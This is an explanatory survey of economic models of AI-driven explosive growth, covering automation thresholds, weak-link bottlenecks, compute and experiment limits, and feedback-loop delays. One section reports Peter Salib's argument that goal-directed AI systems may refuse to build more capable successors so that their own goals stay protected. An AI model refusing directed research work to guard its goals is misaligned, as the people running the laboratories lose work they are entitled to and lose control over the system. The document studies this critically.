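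Korinek and Suh's result is a special case. Their Φ counts all the tasks that machines do, including those that existing machines such as lathes already do, so it equals α + (1−α)·fY. Substituting this into their condition gives the first and last terms of the sum above. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in effect add two more loops, one through AI software and one through chips.

The values they use are as follows.

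| Sector | Automation share | Returns to research | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final goods and services | fY | none | 1 |
| Software research | fS | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | fH | 5 | 5 |
| Research for the rest of the economy | fA | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The last weight is 0.32 divided by a labour share of 0.6. The returns come from earlier studies of how much research past improvements required. In the terms that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use, a value of 5 for hardware means that each doubling of cumulative research inputs brought five doublings of what a dollar of computing buys. With these numbers the condition becomes

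fY + 1·fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA > 1

### How much automation would be enough

The thresholds follow directly.

| Where machines take over tasks | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Every sector equally | about 13% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | about 100% |
| Research for the rest of the economy alone | impossible |

The shares weight tasks by their importance, so 13% of tasks does not mean 13% of jobs. Machines would have to do tasks that make up about an eighth of all work, measured by cost, in shops and hospitals as well as laboratories.

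Hardware research has by far the largest effect. Automating a task there counts five times as much as automating one in goods production, and more than nine times as much as one in general research. Hardware research also accounts for two thirds of the total weight of 7.53, so the 13% figure depends heavily on its returns staying as high as they were in the past. Thompson and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that they will. If the returns in hardware were 1 instead of 5, the threshold for equal automation would rise from 13% to 28%.

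Software research alone is right at the threshold. Automating 83% of it would be enough if its returns are 1.2, but even full automation would fall short if they are 0.8. A little automation elsewhere makes this uncertainty less important. If machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, the sum is 1.33, and it is still above the threshold, at 1.13, if the returns to software research are only 0.8. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use roughly this combination in a simulation that reaches infinity within six years.

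Growth starts to speed up well before the threshold, but most of the speed-up comes shortly before it. If machines automate the same share of tasks in every sector, an initial increase in machine labour leads to a second increase, a third and so on. Below the threshold, these increases add up to a finite total.

| Tasks automated in every sector | Strength of all loops | Total increase, as a multiple of the first |
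|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| 8% | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 4.1 |
| 12% | 0.90 | 10 |
| 13% | 0.98 | 47 |
| 14% | 1.05 | no limit |

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same four researchers for a wider audience, reports that 8% automation would double growth on the balanced growth path. That is more than halfway to the threshold, but growth would still be steady.

Crossing the threshold would not bring rapid growth at once. With dA/dt = A^p and A starting at 1, technology reaches infinity after 2 units of time if p is 1.5, but only after 100 if p is 1.01. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also warn that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach the point where the model breaks down.

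### The sum under full automation

If machines can do every task, all four automation shares equal 1 and the sum is about 7.5. A 1% rise in machine labour would eventually cause a further rise of about 7.5%, through better chips, better software, more output and better technology in general. The sum is far above the threshold, so the estimates behind it could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

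The terms for software and hardware are the most doubtful parts of the sum, since algorithms may approach a limit and chips may reach physical limits. If progress in both stopped completely, the sum would still be 1.53. Production contributes 1, because machines that can do all the work can also double their own number, as in Y = bK. That alone would give constant growth. Research in the rest of the economy adds 0.53, and any positive amount would be enough for acceleration. If the returns to that research were 0.1 instead of 0.32, the sum would still be 1.17.

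Scarce resources weaken this argument because the economy cannot then double everything it uses. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include a version in which a fixed factor, such as land, accounts for 10% of production. Labour's weight in output falls from 60% to 54%, and that of ordinary capital falls from 40% to 36%. Reinvestment now multiplies the initial effect on output by 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56. Production therefore contributes 0.84 instead of 1, and research contributes 0.50 instead of 0.53, for a total of 1.34.

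Production alone no longer sustains growth in this version, so research has to make up the difference. It does so whenever the returns to research exceed the fixed factor's share of production. With returns of 0.32, land and ores would prevent an explosion only if they accounted for about a third of production. Natural resources currently receive less than 5% of income, but if machines cannot easily replace them, their share could approach 100%, and the returns needed for an explosion would approach 1. Korinek and Suh expect that fixed factors will eventually hold back both production and research, but their model of explosive growth leaves these factors out.

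### Why the threshold can be so low

At the 13% threshold, people still do 87% of the tasks, but they don't limit the whole economy because the model multiplies tasks together with an elasticity of substitution of 1. More of one task can then always make up for too little of another. If machines do 13% of the tasks in a laboratory, adding machine labour can raise the laboratory's effort without limit, even if people do the same amount of everything else. Ten times as much machine labour raises effort by 35%, a thousand times as much raises it 2.5-fold, and a million times as much raises it 6-fold.

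This seems implausible for many kinds of work. A laboratory with a million times as many chip designs, but no more people to test them, would probably not produce six times as many useful chips. If the elasticity were 0.5, even unlimited machine labour in those 13% of tasks would raise effort by only about 15%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues acknowledge that their basic model omits such bottlenecks, which they consider important. They show that growth can still become explosive if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

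The assumption about substitution matters much more for the 13% threshold than for the result under full automation. When machines do every task, none depends on a fixed number of people, and the economy can add machines wherever they are scarce. Substitution then matters mainly for natural resources and for tasks at which machines improve slowly.

### Enough computers to do the work

An automation share measures what machines do, which is limited by the available computing power. Aghion and colleagues therefore add a condition to their model that automating another task raises output only if there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each remaining one. In Korinek and Suh's model, when machines are too scarce, people continue to do some of the tasks that machines could do, and each added machine has the same effect as one more worker.

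This can make the loops much weaker. Suppose AI systems can do every task, but there is only enough computing power for one virtual worker per 100 people. An extra 1% of machine labour then raises total labour by about 0.01%, so the effective automation share is 1%. With the weights above, the loops' strength is about 0.07. To reach the 13% threshold in every sector, the economy would need at least 15 virtual workers per 100 people.

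Automating research would take far fewer computers than automating the whole economy because research employs far fewer people. If software were as efficient as the brain and all the chips did research, Trammell and Korinek's estimate of 10 million virtual researchers, about the number of human researchers, would give research an effective share of about 50%. The same chips spread over the entire economy would make hardly any difference. The calculation for a fully automated economy therefore applies only after investors have built a very large number of computers.

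### More researchers at the same time

The condition also treats each r as a constant, which means that doubling research effort has the same proportional effect whether a field starts with a thousand researchers or a trillion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, disputes this. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Yet in the usual models, enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed.

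In Trammell's alternative, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and coordinating their work. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one such technology, since engineers could use it to test many changes at once. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are another. He thinks the number of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. Automation could make coordination technology the tighter limit by multiplying researchers very quickly.

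If coordination technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research can raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

More computers would not remove the limit. Running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result is infeasible, because an AI model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Many computations also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, but not an unlimited one.

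He still thinks automating research will probably cause an explosion, but he objects that past data on r cannot establish this, because nobody has measured how quickly coordination improves. One could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and see when extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit moves.

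The usual models also assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. The paper's model separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that it can do at all. Greater efficiency is like having more researchers of the same kind, while greater capability lets AI take over tasks that no number of weaker copies could do.

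In the sum above, progress in AI can therefore raise the automation shares as well as the amount of machine labour. The thresholds are calculated for fixed shares. If better AI systems also do a larger part of the research that improves them, software research could start below the threshold and cross it through its own progress.

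## Tasks, materials and decisions that can hold the whole economy back

The 13% threshold assumes that tasks can replace one another fairly easily. If they complement each other instead, an economy that has automated 99% of its work may fall far short of one that has automated all of it.

### The last few per cent of tasks

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is a harmonic mean. Let H be the amount of work in tasks that only people can do and M the amount in all other tasks, both equal to 1 today. If the human tasks have weight w, output is

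Y = 1 / (w/H + (1−w)/M)

As machines improve, M grows and the second term shrinks towards zero, but w/H stays where it is. Output can therefore never exceed H/w.

| Machine work (M) | Output if w = 10% | Output if w = 1% | Output if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| unlimited | 10 | 100 | unlimited |

When machines do ten times as much work as today, an economy that is 99% automated produces nearly as much as a fully automated one. But the fully automated economy produces eleven times as much as the other when machines do a thousand times as much work as today. Rapid early growth is therefore weak evidence about whether growth will later hit a limit.

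The people who do the last 1% of the work would become very well paid. Their tasks account for 1% of all costs at the start and 91% once machine work has grown a thousandfold. Spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.

The ceilings of 10 and 100 apply only if the amount of human work in the remaining tasks stays the same. If people are useful in only 10% of tasks and all workers move into those tasks, each one gets ten times as many workers, and the ceiling rises from 10 to 100. If people are useful in only 1% of tasks, the ceiling rises from 100 to 10,000.

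Continued automation also raises the ceiling on output. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, growth settles at a constant rate and doesn't speed up, even if this continues for centuries. With an elasticity of 0.5, if the share of tasks done by humans shrinks by 1% a year, the ceiling rises by about 2% a year.

### How weak the links are

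In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls tasks of this kind weak links. His example is that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He also notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as the computers people had in the 1970s, yet its users are not 100 million times more productive. He expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

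Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much an economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of output, total output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ now stands for the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from infinite software (2% of output) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (a third of output) |
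|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, at which infinite cognitive work raises output by just under a fifth. The gain depends heavily on this choice. In the table, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.75 makes it almost five times as large.

These calculations describe a single moment. Over time, the extra cognitive work would help automate physical tasks, so Jones and Tonetti also model an economy in which new ideas make machines better and machines take over part of the search for ideas. To get realistic numbers for the model, they had ChatGPT list the tasks in several US industries and estimate which ones machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and have since taken over about 1.7% of the remaining ones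 each year. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If businesses had kept the 1950 division of tasks while machines improved as they did, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth by 2023.

In a simulation that continues this pattern, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have taken over 4.2% of the remaining tasks each year. Income then explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, and becomes infinite around 2060. If machines could never do 5% of the tasks, automating the rest would raise output about 3.6-fold by the formula above. After that, growth would depend on how quickly people improved at the last 5%.

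The historical estimates are uncertain. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the lower bound on machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Raising the elasticity to 0.5 makes the lost growth 134% of actual growth, so productivity would have fallen without further automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. It summarizes a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave a month before the version with the figures above.

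*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and people who work on AI to weak links. Some critics accept the model's logic but expect faster automation. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, because its author expects machines to take over tasks earlier than Jones does.

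### Automation that outruns the bottleneck

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues showed that growth can still explode if machines take over tasks fast enough, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates how fast this must happen in software research. Its model keeps the numbers of human researchers and computers fixed. If a share h of the research tasks requires people, even unlimited machine labour cannot raise research effort above L × h^(−1/(1−σ)), where L is the number of human researchers.

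Suppose that each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks h by μ (mu) per cent and lets a given computer do η (eta) per cent more research. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if two conditions both hold:

r × μ/(1−σ) > 1

r × η > 1

The upper condition, on capability, is that the shrinking human share must raise the ceiling faster than new discoveries become harder. With r = 1 and σ = 0.5, μ must be above 0.5, so each doubling of the technology must remove more than 29% of the remaining human share. If the share fell from 50% to 35% and then to 25% over two doublings, it would be at the limit.

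The lower condition is about efficiency, or how much work each computer does, and greater capability can't replace it. When AI learns to do more kinds of research, the same computers have to cover more tasks. Machine labour eventually becomes so scarce that total effort is the sum of human and machine labour, as in Korinek and Suh's model, and further growth requires each computer to do more work.

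In this model people always do some of the research. If both conditions hold, technology still reaches infinity at a finite date, and the human share shrinks to zero as that date approaches.

The paper estimates each left-hand side from recent progress in AI. For capability, it uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Combined with an assumption about how many research tasks are very long, this gives 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulated cases, and efficiency is the tighter limit in 80%.

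The estimate for capability assumes that the remaining human tasks are longer versions of tasks that AI already does. But choosing a research direction or persuading a company to fund it may be difficult for reasons other than length, and longer time horizons would then shrink the human share more slowly. The model also includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments.

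### Experiments and computing power

If a laboratory got a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more computers for experiments, the researchers might choose their experiments better and learn the same amount from fewer of them, or most of them might wait for a turn on the machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

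*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models research effort as a combination of computing power and labour, where AI systems can supply all the labour. If the stock of computers is fixed, whether an explosion in software can occur depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs.

- If it is above 1, labour can replace computing power, and the usual condition applies: r must exceed 1.
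- If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1.
- If it is below 1, the computers put a ceiling on research effort, and an explosion requires discoveries to become easier as technology advances.

Whitfill and Wu find the last requirement implausible because, if it held, a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an explosion.

In the middle case, the result depends heavily on labour's weight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets it at 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. An explosion driven by cognitive labour alone would then require r to exceed about 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are only about a third of the cost of training AI models. With a weight of one third, r would have to exceed 3.

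To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to staff. If companies can easily replace staff with computers, they should buy much more computing power per employee when its relative price falls. The data are 27 yearly observations of individual companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages went along with about 2.6% more computing per employee.

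However, researchers who want to improve large models may have to experiment on large models, and the largest models grew enormously during this period. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to full scale. Computing became much cheaper per unit, but each of these experiments used so many more units that its cost rose faster than wages. In this version, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

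The same data thus support opposite conclusions and are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed. The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation fits the data almost perfectly. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

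Whitfill and Wu say their checks broadly confirm both results. But when they calculate the price of computing differently, the first estimate falls to 0.89, below the critical value of 1. When they use only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate is 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

An experiment could settle the question more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose running the experiment with AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

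### Data, energy and construction

More researchers and computers may do little to improve AI if good training data run out. Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better data. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish filtering the text used in a model's early training, which probably brings a one-time gain, from preparing the tasks it practises on later. AI systems could help design these tasks, so the supply of practice data might grow as AI improves. Another view is that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

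Computers need electricity and buildings in nearly fixed proportions. Suppose factories make 40% more chips each year, but the power supply to data centres grows by only 15%. After a while, usable computing power also grows by 15% a year, and the extra chips sit in warehouses. A shortage of transformers, cooling equipment or construction crews can have the same effect.

Full automation would ease these shortages, because a lack of electricity would make it profitable to move machines from making chips to building power plants. The electricity supply would then grow along with the stock of machines, unless it depended on something fixed, such as land.

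Before full automation, money can also run short. If a country spent 2% of its output on AI and doubled that spending every year while output stayed the same, AI would take 64% of output after five years and need more than all of it a year later. Productivity may not grow fast enough to pay for the continued expansion of AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues list this among the main reasons to doubt an acceleration.

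More capable AI can also raise output or company revenue, which pays for the computers and data that make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could produce an acceleration even if algorithms stayed the same. As with other loops, the product of the elasticities has to exceed 1. One elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and the other is the percentage by which capability rises with 1% more computing power and data for training. The loop would be slower than one in software because people or machines have to build the computers.

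### Acceleration in work that is easy to check

AI could also improve very quickly at some kinds of work while its progress at others hardly speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce most economic value. The feedback loop in AI research requires only narrow capabilities. An AI system that became better at making programs run faster could help build a successor that was better at it again, even if neither could run a hospital.

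As algorithms improve, further improvements might add less to AI's broad capabilities. Suppose algorithms first improve by 10% a year, and each 1% improvement makes AI 0.5% better at running hospitals. This ability then grows by 5% a year. If algorithms later improve by 20% a year but each 1% makes AI only 0.25% better at running hospitals, the ability still grows by 5% a year. This could happen if broader work, such as running a hospital, requires data that better algorithms cannot supply.

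Work that is easy to check would probably accelerate first. A computer can verify a mathematical proof or time a program within seconds, but it may take years to tell whether a business decision was good. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely in software, games and mathematics than in messier fields. They add that it could spread if a narrow system discovered an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which could help AI with nearly everything.

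The same unevenness occurs within AI research and can produce a growth spurt, an acceleration that soon ends. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If that step needs only a tenth as much computing power, the total falls to 55% of its original level. If it needs none, the total falls to 50%, so efficiency can at most double. Overall efficiency is again a harmonic mean, limited by the step that AI can't improve.

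A spurt can also end because the step being improved is close to its limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, researchers can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to verify, such as in running models more efficiently, and less in designing new model architectures, where each test is expensive. They recommend recording which parts of AI research improve fastest, because rapid progress in a few easy parts could produce a high average.

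Even under full automation, machines may improve faster at some tasks than at others. If machines became a thousand times better at designing drugs but no better at testing them, most of the machines designing drugs would have to be moved to testing. Output could keep growing as long as the number of machines grew, but the improvements in design would add little to that growth.

### Limits that people choose

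Even if acceleration is technically possible, it depends on permission to build and use the machines. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*, and projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled there within three years. They add that even small obstacles to deploying AI models would reduce the revenue that pays for more computers.

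Developers or governments could also pause the training of new models. Existing AI systems would continue to work in factories and laboratories, so a pause would stop the feedback loop that runs through better AI, but not the others. It would slow progress more if the acceleration came mainly from better AI than if it came mainly from having more machines.

A law that reserves certain tasks for people can permanently limit output. If a human official had to approve each new medicine, mine and power station, machines could prepare millions of applications, but the number of officials and their reading speed would limit approvals. If the number of approvals stayed constant, output could not exceed a hundred times its initial level, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a weight of 1% for the reserved tasks.

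Keeping such a limit would sacrifice more output as the economy approached it. Under the harmonic mean, a 1% increase in approvals raises output by almost 1% once output is near the ceiling. Governments would face strong pressure to hire more officials, let each approval cover more projects or hand the decisions to machines. A country that kept the rule could also fall behind others that dropped it. Such limits may last if people value control more than the lost output, but economic models cannot predict that choice.

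### Whether AI systems would improve themselves

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib disputes Good's assumption that a machine able to design a better machine will do so. He argues that a more capable AI system may threaten its less capable predecessor for the same reasons that it may threaten people. He uses words such as "fear" metaphorically, to describe how a system that pursues a goal would act.

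In Salib's example, an AI system whose goal is to make paper clips builds a more powerful system to collect steel. The new system starts to dismantle the computers the old one runs on. Giving the new system the same goal may not help. If each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two compete for the same steel, and the more capable one wins. Salib argues that an AI system would face a similar problem if it rewrote its own code, because it could not be sure that the result would still pursue its goal.

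Whether a system holds back from improving itself depends on whether it first learns to do so, to recognise the danger that a successor won't share its goals, or to prevent that danger. A system that can improve itself but can't yet see the danger may go ahead, and one that can reliably pass on its goals has no reason to stop. Salib thinks most systems will recognise the danger before they can remove it, since people of ordinary intelligence understand the problem and even experts haven't solved it. He predicts that AI progress will level off for a time around human ability, at least if AI systems get to decide.

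AI systems would also have to avoid an arms race in which each one improves itself because it expects the others to. Salib cites work in game theory suggesting that AI systems could cooperate more easily than people do.

Salib's argument applies only to AI systems that pursue lasting goals of their own and can decide whether to take part in AI research. An agent that runs whatever experiment it is given may have no goal that a successor could endanger. As long as people run the laboratories, they can also replace any system that refuses to help. AI systems already contribute to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Those systems may lack the goals or foresight that Salib has in mind, so their behaviour is weak evidence against his prediction.

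If he is right, only one part of technology in a fully automated economy would be affected. AI systems that refused to build more capable successors could still design better motors, mines and solar panels. They could also design better chips and use them to run more copies of themselves, as long as they did not see the copies as rivals.

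## How delays and limits shape an acceleration

In the models of explosive growth above, the level of technology becomes infinite at a finite date. That can't happen, so an acceleration has to end or change its form before then. How far it goes depends on how long one improvement takes to produce the next and on how many improvements are left to find.

### Acceleration that never reaches infinity

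Growth accelerates under both dA/dt = A^p, with p above 1, and dA/dt = A × log A, but only the first equation sends technology to infinity at a finite date. Ord gives a general test that separates the two cases. Let f(A) be the speed at which technology advances when its level is A. A small advance dA then takes dA/f(A) units of time, so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

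t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, growth is explosive. If it is infinite, technology has a finite level at every date. (The test assumes that f(A) never falls to zero, since progress would then stop.)

Adding up the doubling times gives the same answer. In the table, the first path starts at A = 1 and the second at A = 2.

| Doubling | Time needed if dA/dt = A^1.5 | Time needed if dA/dt = A × log A |
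|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 2nd | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3rd | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 5th | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 10th | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 20th | 0.0008 | 0.05 |
| All doublings together | 2 | unlimited |

On the second path, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n units of time, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Growth is still extremely fast. Technology rises from 2 to 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four. This is double-exponential growth, A = A₀^(e^t), in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

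The second and third doublings take the same time on both paths, so someone who measured only those could not tell which path technology was on. Ord concludes that data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out explosive growth unless one already knows the form of the equation. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be a dramatic acceleration, but technology would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued.

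Ord thinks the formula A × log A could describe a population of AI researchers who benefit a little from one another's results, so that each one's output rises with the logarithm of their number. But crowding or harder problems could easily make growth depart from this formula. When feedback is continuous, growth that accelerates without reaching infinity in finite time is a narrow exception, but it becomes the normal case once each feedback cycle takes time.

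### The generation time

A better chip speeds up research only after engineers have designed it, a factory has made it and technicians have installed it. Ord therefore replaces the smooth equation with a series of steps, one for each trip round the feedback loop. The length of a step is the generation time.

Suppose each loop takes a year and raises technology by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, technology reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million after five years. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year. The yearly version never does, because only a finite number of loops fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount, however large.

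Explosive growth therefore requires infinitely many loops in a finite time, so the generation time has to approach zero, and do so quickly enough. If the nth loop takes 1/n years, 100 loops take 5.2 years and a million take 14.4 years, but infinitely many never finish. If the first loop takes a year and each later loop takes half as long as the one before, all of them finish within two years, and technology reaches infinity even if each loop adds only 1 to its level. Ord proves that the loop times must add up to a finite total and the improvements must add up to an infinite one, so bigger improvements cannot make up for loops that shorten too slowly.

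The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such an acceleration in 1985. Computers were doubling in speed about every two years. If AI systems took over the work of improving them, he reasoned, each doubling would also make the researchers twice as fast and halve the time to the next. The doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all of them would fit into four years. But about two weeks before the end, the chip industry would have to design and manufacture a new generation of chips in a week, and about two hours before the end, in an hour.

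A lower limit on the generation time keeps technology from reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose each loop improves technology by 10%, the first loop takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Without a lower limit, technology would reach infinity after ten years. If no loop can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after 9.2 years, when technology has improved about tenfold and the growth rate has risen from 10% to 214% a year. Growth then continues at that rate, and technology reaches 23 times its initial level ten years after the start.

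Ord considers a sequence like this plausible for AI. Automation would first shorten the loop and make growth accelerate. Growth would then continue at a high but constant rate until improvements ran out and technology levelled off. Once the loop could get no shorter, the growth rate could keep rising only if each trip around it brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

The condition for explosive growth in an economy with several sectors is that the loop strengths sum to more than 1. A sum above 1 can still indicate acceleration, but the date at which the model reaches infinity depends on the assumption that the loops have no minimum duration.

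### Training runs, chip plants and mines

Ord notes that the loops by which AI can improve itself take anywhere from seconds to decades. An AI agent can rewrite the program that organises its work within seconds. Improving a model's main training takes months. Replacing the current method of printing circuits on the most advanced chips could take decades. The shortest loops affect only a small part of the process, so they probably run out of improvements quickly. An agent that reorganised its work a thousand times a day would soon have little left to gain unless someone also improved the underlying model.

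The delay from training is the easiest to estimate. Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from the estimate that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Training a leading model takes about three months, and doubling the pace of the whole cycle also requires halving that time. Researchers can halve it by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, rather than to train a more capable model. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

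The delay is much longer if AI research becomes automated suddenly, before companies have had a reason to shorten training. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining, 10 months if the first training run takes 30 days and 16 months if it takes 100 days. Improvements that work without retraining, such as better use of tools, would reduce the delay. The simulations also let training runs become arbitrarily short. With a lower limit on training time, the early acceleration would be much the same, but growth would later become steady.

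In the loops through factories and mines, a lower limit is even more likely. Suppose a better design for a mining robot takes four months to build and ship, and the extra ore takes five months to become parts for the next robots. Building ten times as many robots in parallel wouldn't shorten either period. If each nine-month loop doubled the stock of machines, the stock would grow about 2.5-fold a year. To grow faster, the machine economy would have to shorten its transport, smelting and construction times or more than double its stock in each loop. Better technology can do both for a while, but hardening concrete and shipping goods across oceans will still take time.

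Fast loops can keep running while slow ones finish. While machines build one power station, AI systems could complete dozens of rounds of software improvement. Waiting for the power station starts to slow progress once the software can't improve further without more electricity. Ord's analysis does not cover several loops of different lengths that feed into one another, and it gives no estimate of the shortest possible generation time. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for training.

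### Gain, losses and hardening

Generation time determines how often improvements compound. Whether they compound at all depends on how much further improvement each one causes. Burtsev measures this with the recursive reproduction number

R = χa/σ

Here a is the percentage by which research would become more productive if AI became 1% better and researchers could make full use of it. χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain left after checking, training and deployment, and σ is the hardening.

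If a laboratory has a gain of 3 and a hardening of 1, and 40% of the gain survives, its R is 1.2, which is above criticality. If AI agents then produce results faster than the laboratory can check them, and the surviving fraction drops to 30%, R falls to 0.9 even though the AI systems are as good as before.

R determines how the pace of progress changes, whatever the initial pace. The two hypothetical laboratories below both have a hardening of 1, and the example ignores delays for now.

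- The fast laboratory doubles its technology in six months, but its R is only 0.8. Each further doubling takes 15% longer than the last.
- The slow laboratory needs five years for its first doubling, but its R is 1.2. Each further doubling takes 13% less time than the last.

After ten years, the fast laboratory has improved its technology about a thousandfold and the slow one less than fivefold. The slow laboratory would overtake it within 39 years if R stayed the same and the loop had no delay, but at the ten-year mark nearly everyone would say that the fast one was the one taking off. Ord makes a related point about safety, that research running at ten times human speed would produce a decade of progress every year even if it never accelerated further.

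Delays limit how quickly the slow laboratory could take off. If a discovery puts it slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, each trip of the discovery's effects round the loop can multiply that lead by at most R. If a trip takes τ (tau) years, the lead can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ per year. With R = 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the limit is ln(1.5)/0.5 = 0.81, or 81% a year, compounded continuously. At that rate, the lead would double in about ten months.

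The laboratory approaches this limit only if its research is already very fast. The table uses Burtsev's equation with R = 1.5, a hardening of 1, and a delay of half a year. All rates are continuous.

| Pace of progress before the discovery | Growth of the lead |
|---|---|
| 20% a year | 9% a year |
| 100% a year | 29% a year |
| 1,000% a year | 68% a year |
| unlimited | 81% a year |

If the pace increases fiftyfold, the lead grows seven to eight times as fast. Even with unlimited research, its growth rate cannot exceed 81%, but halving the delay would double that limit to 162%.

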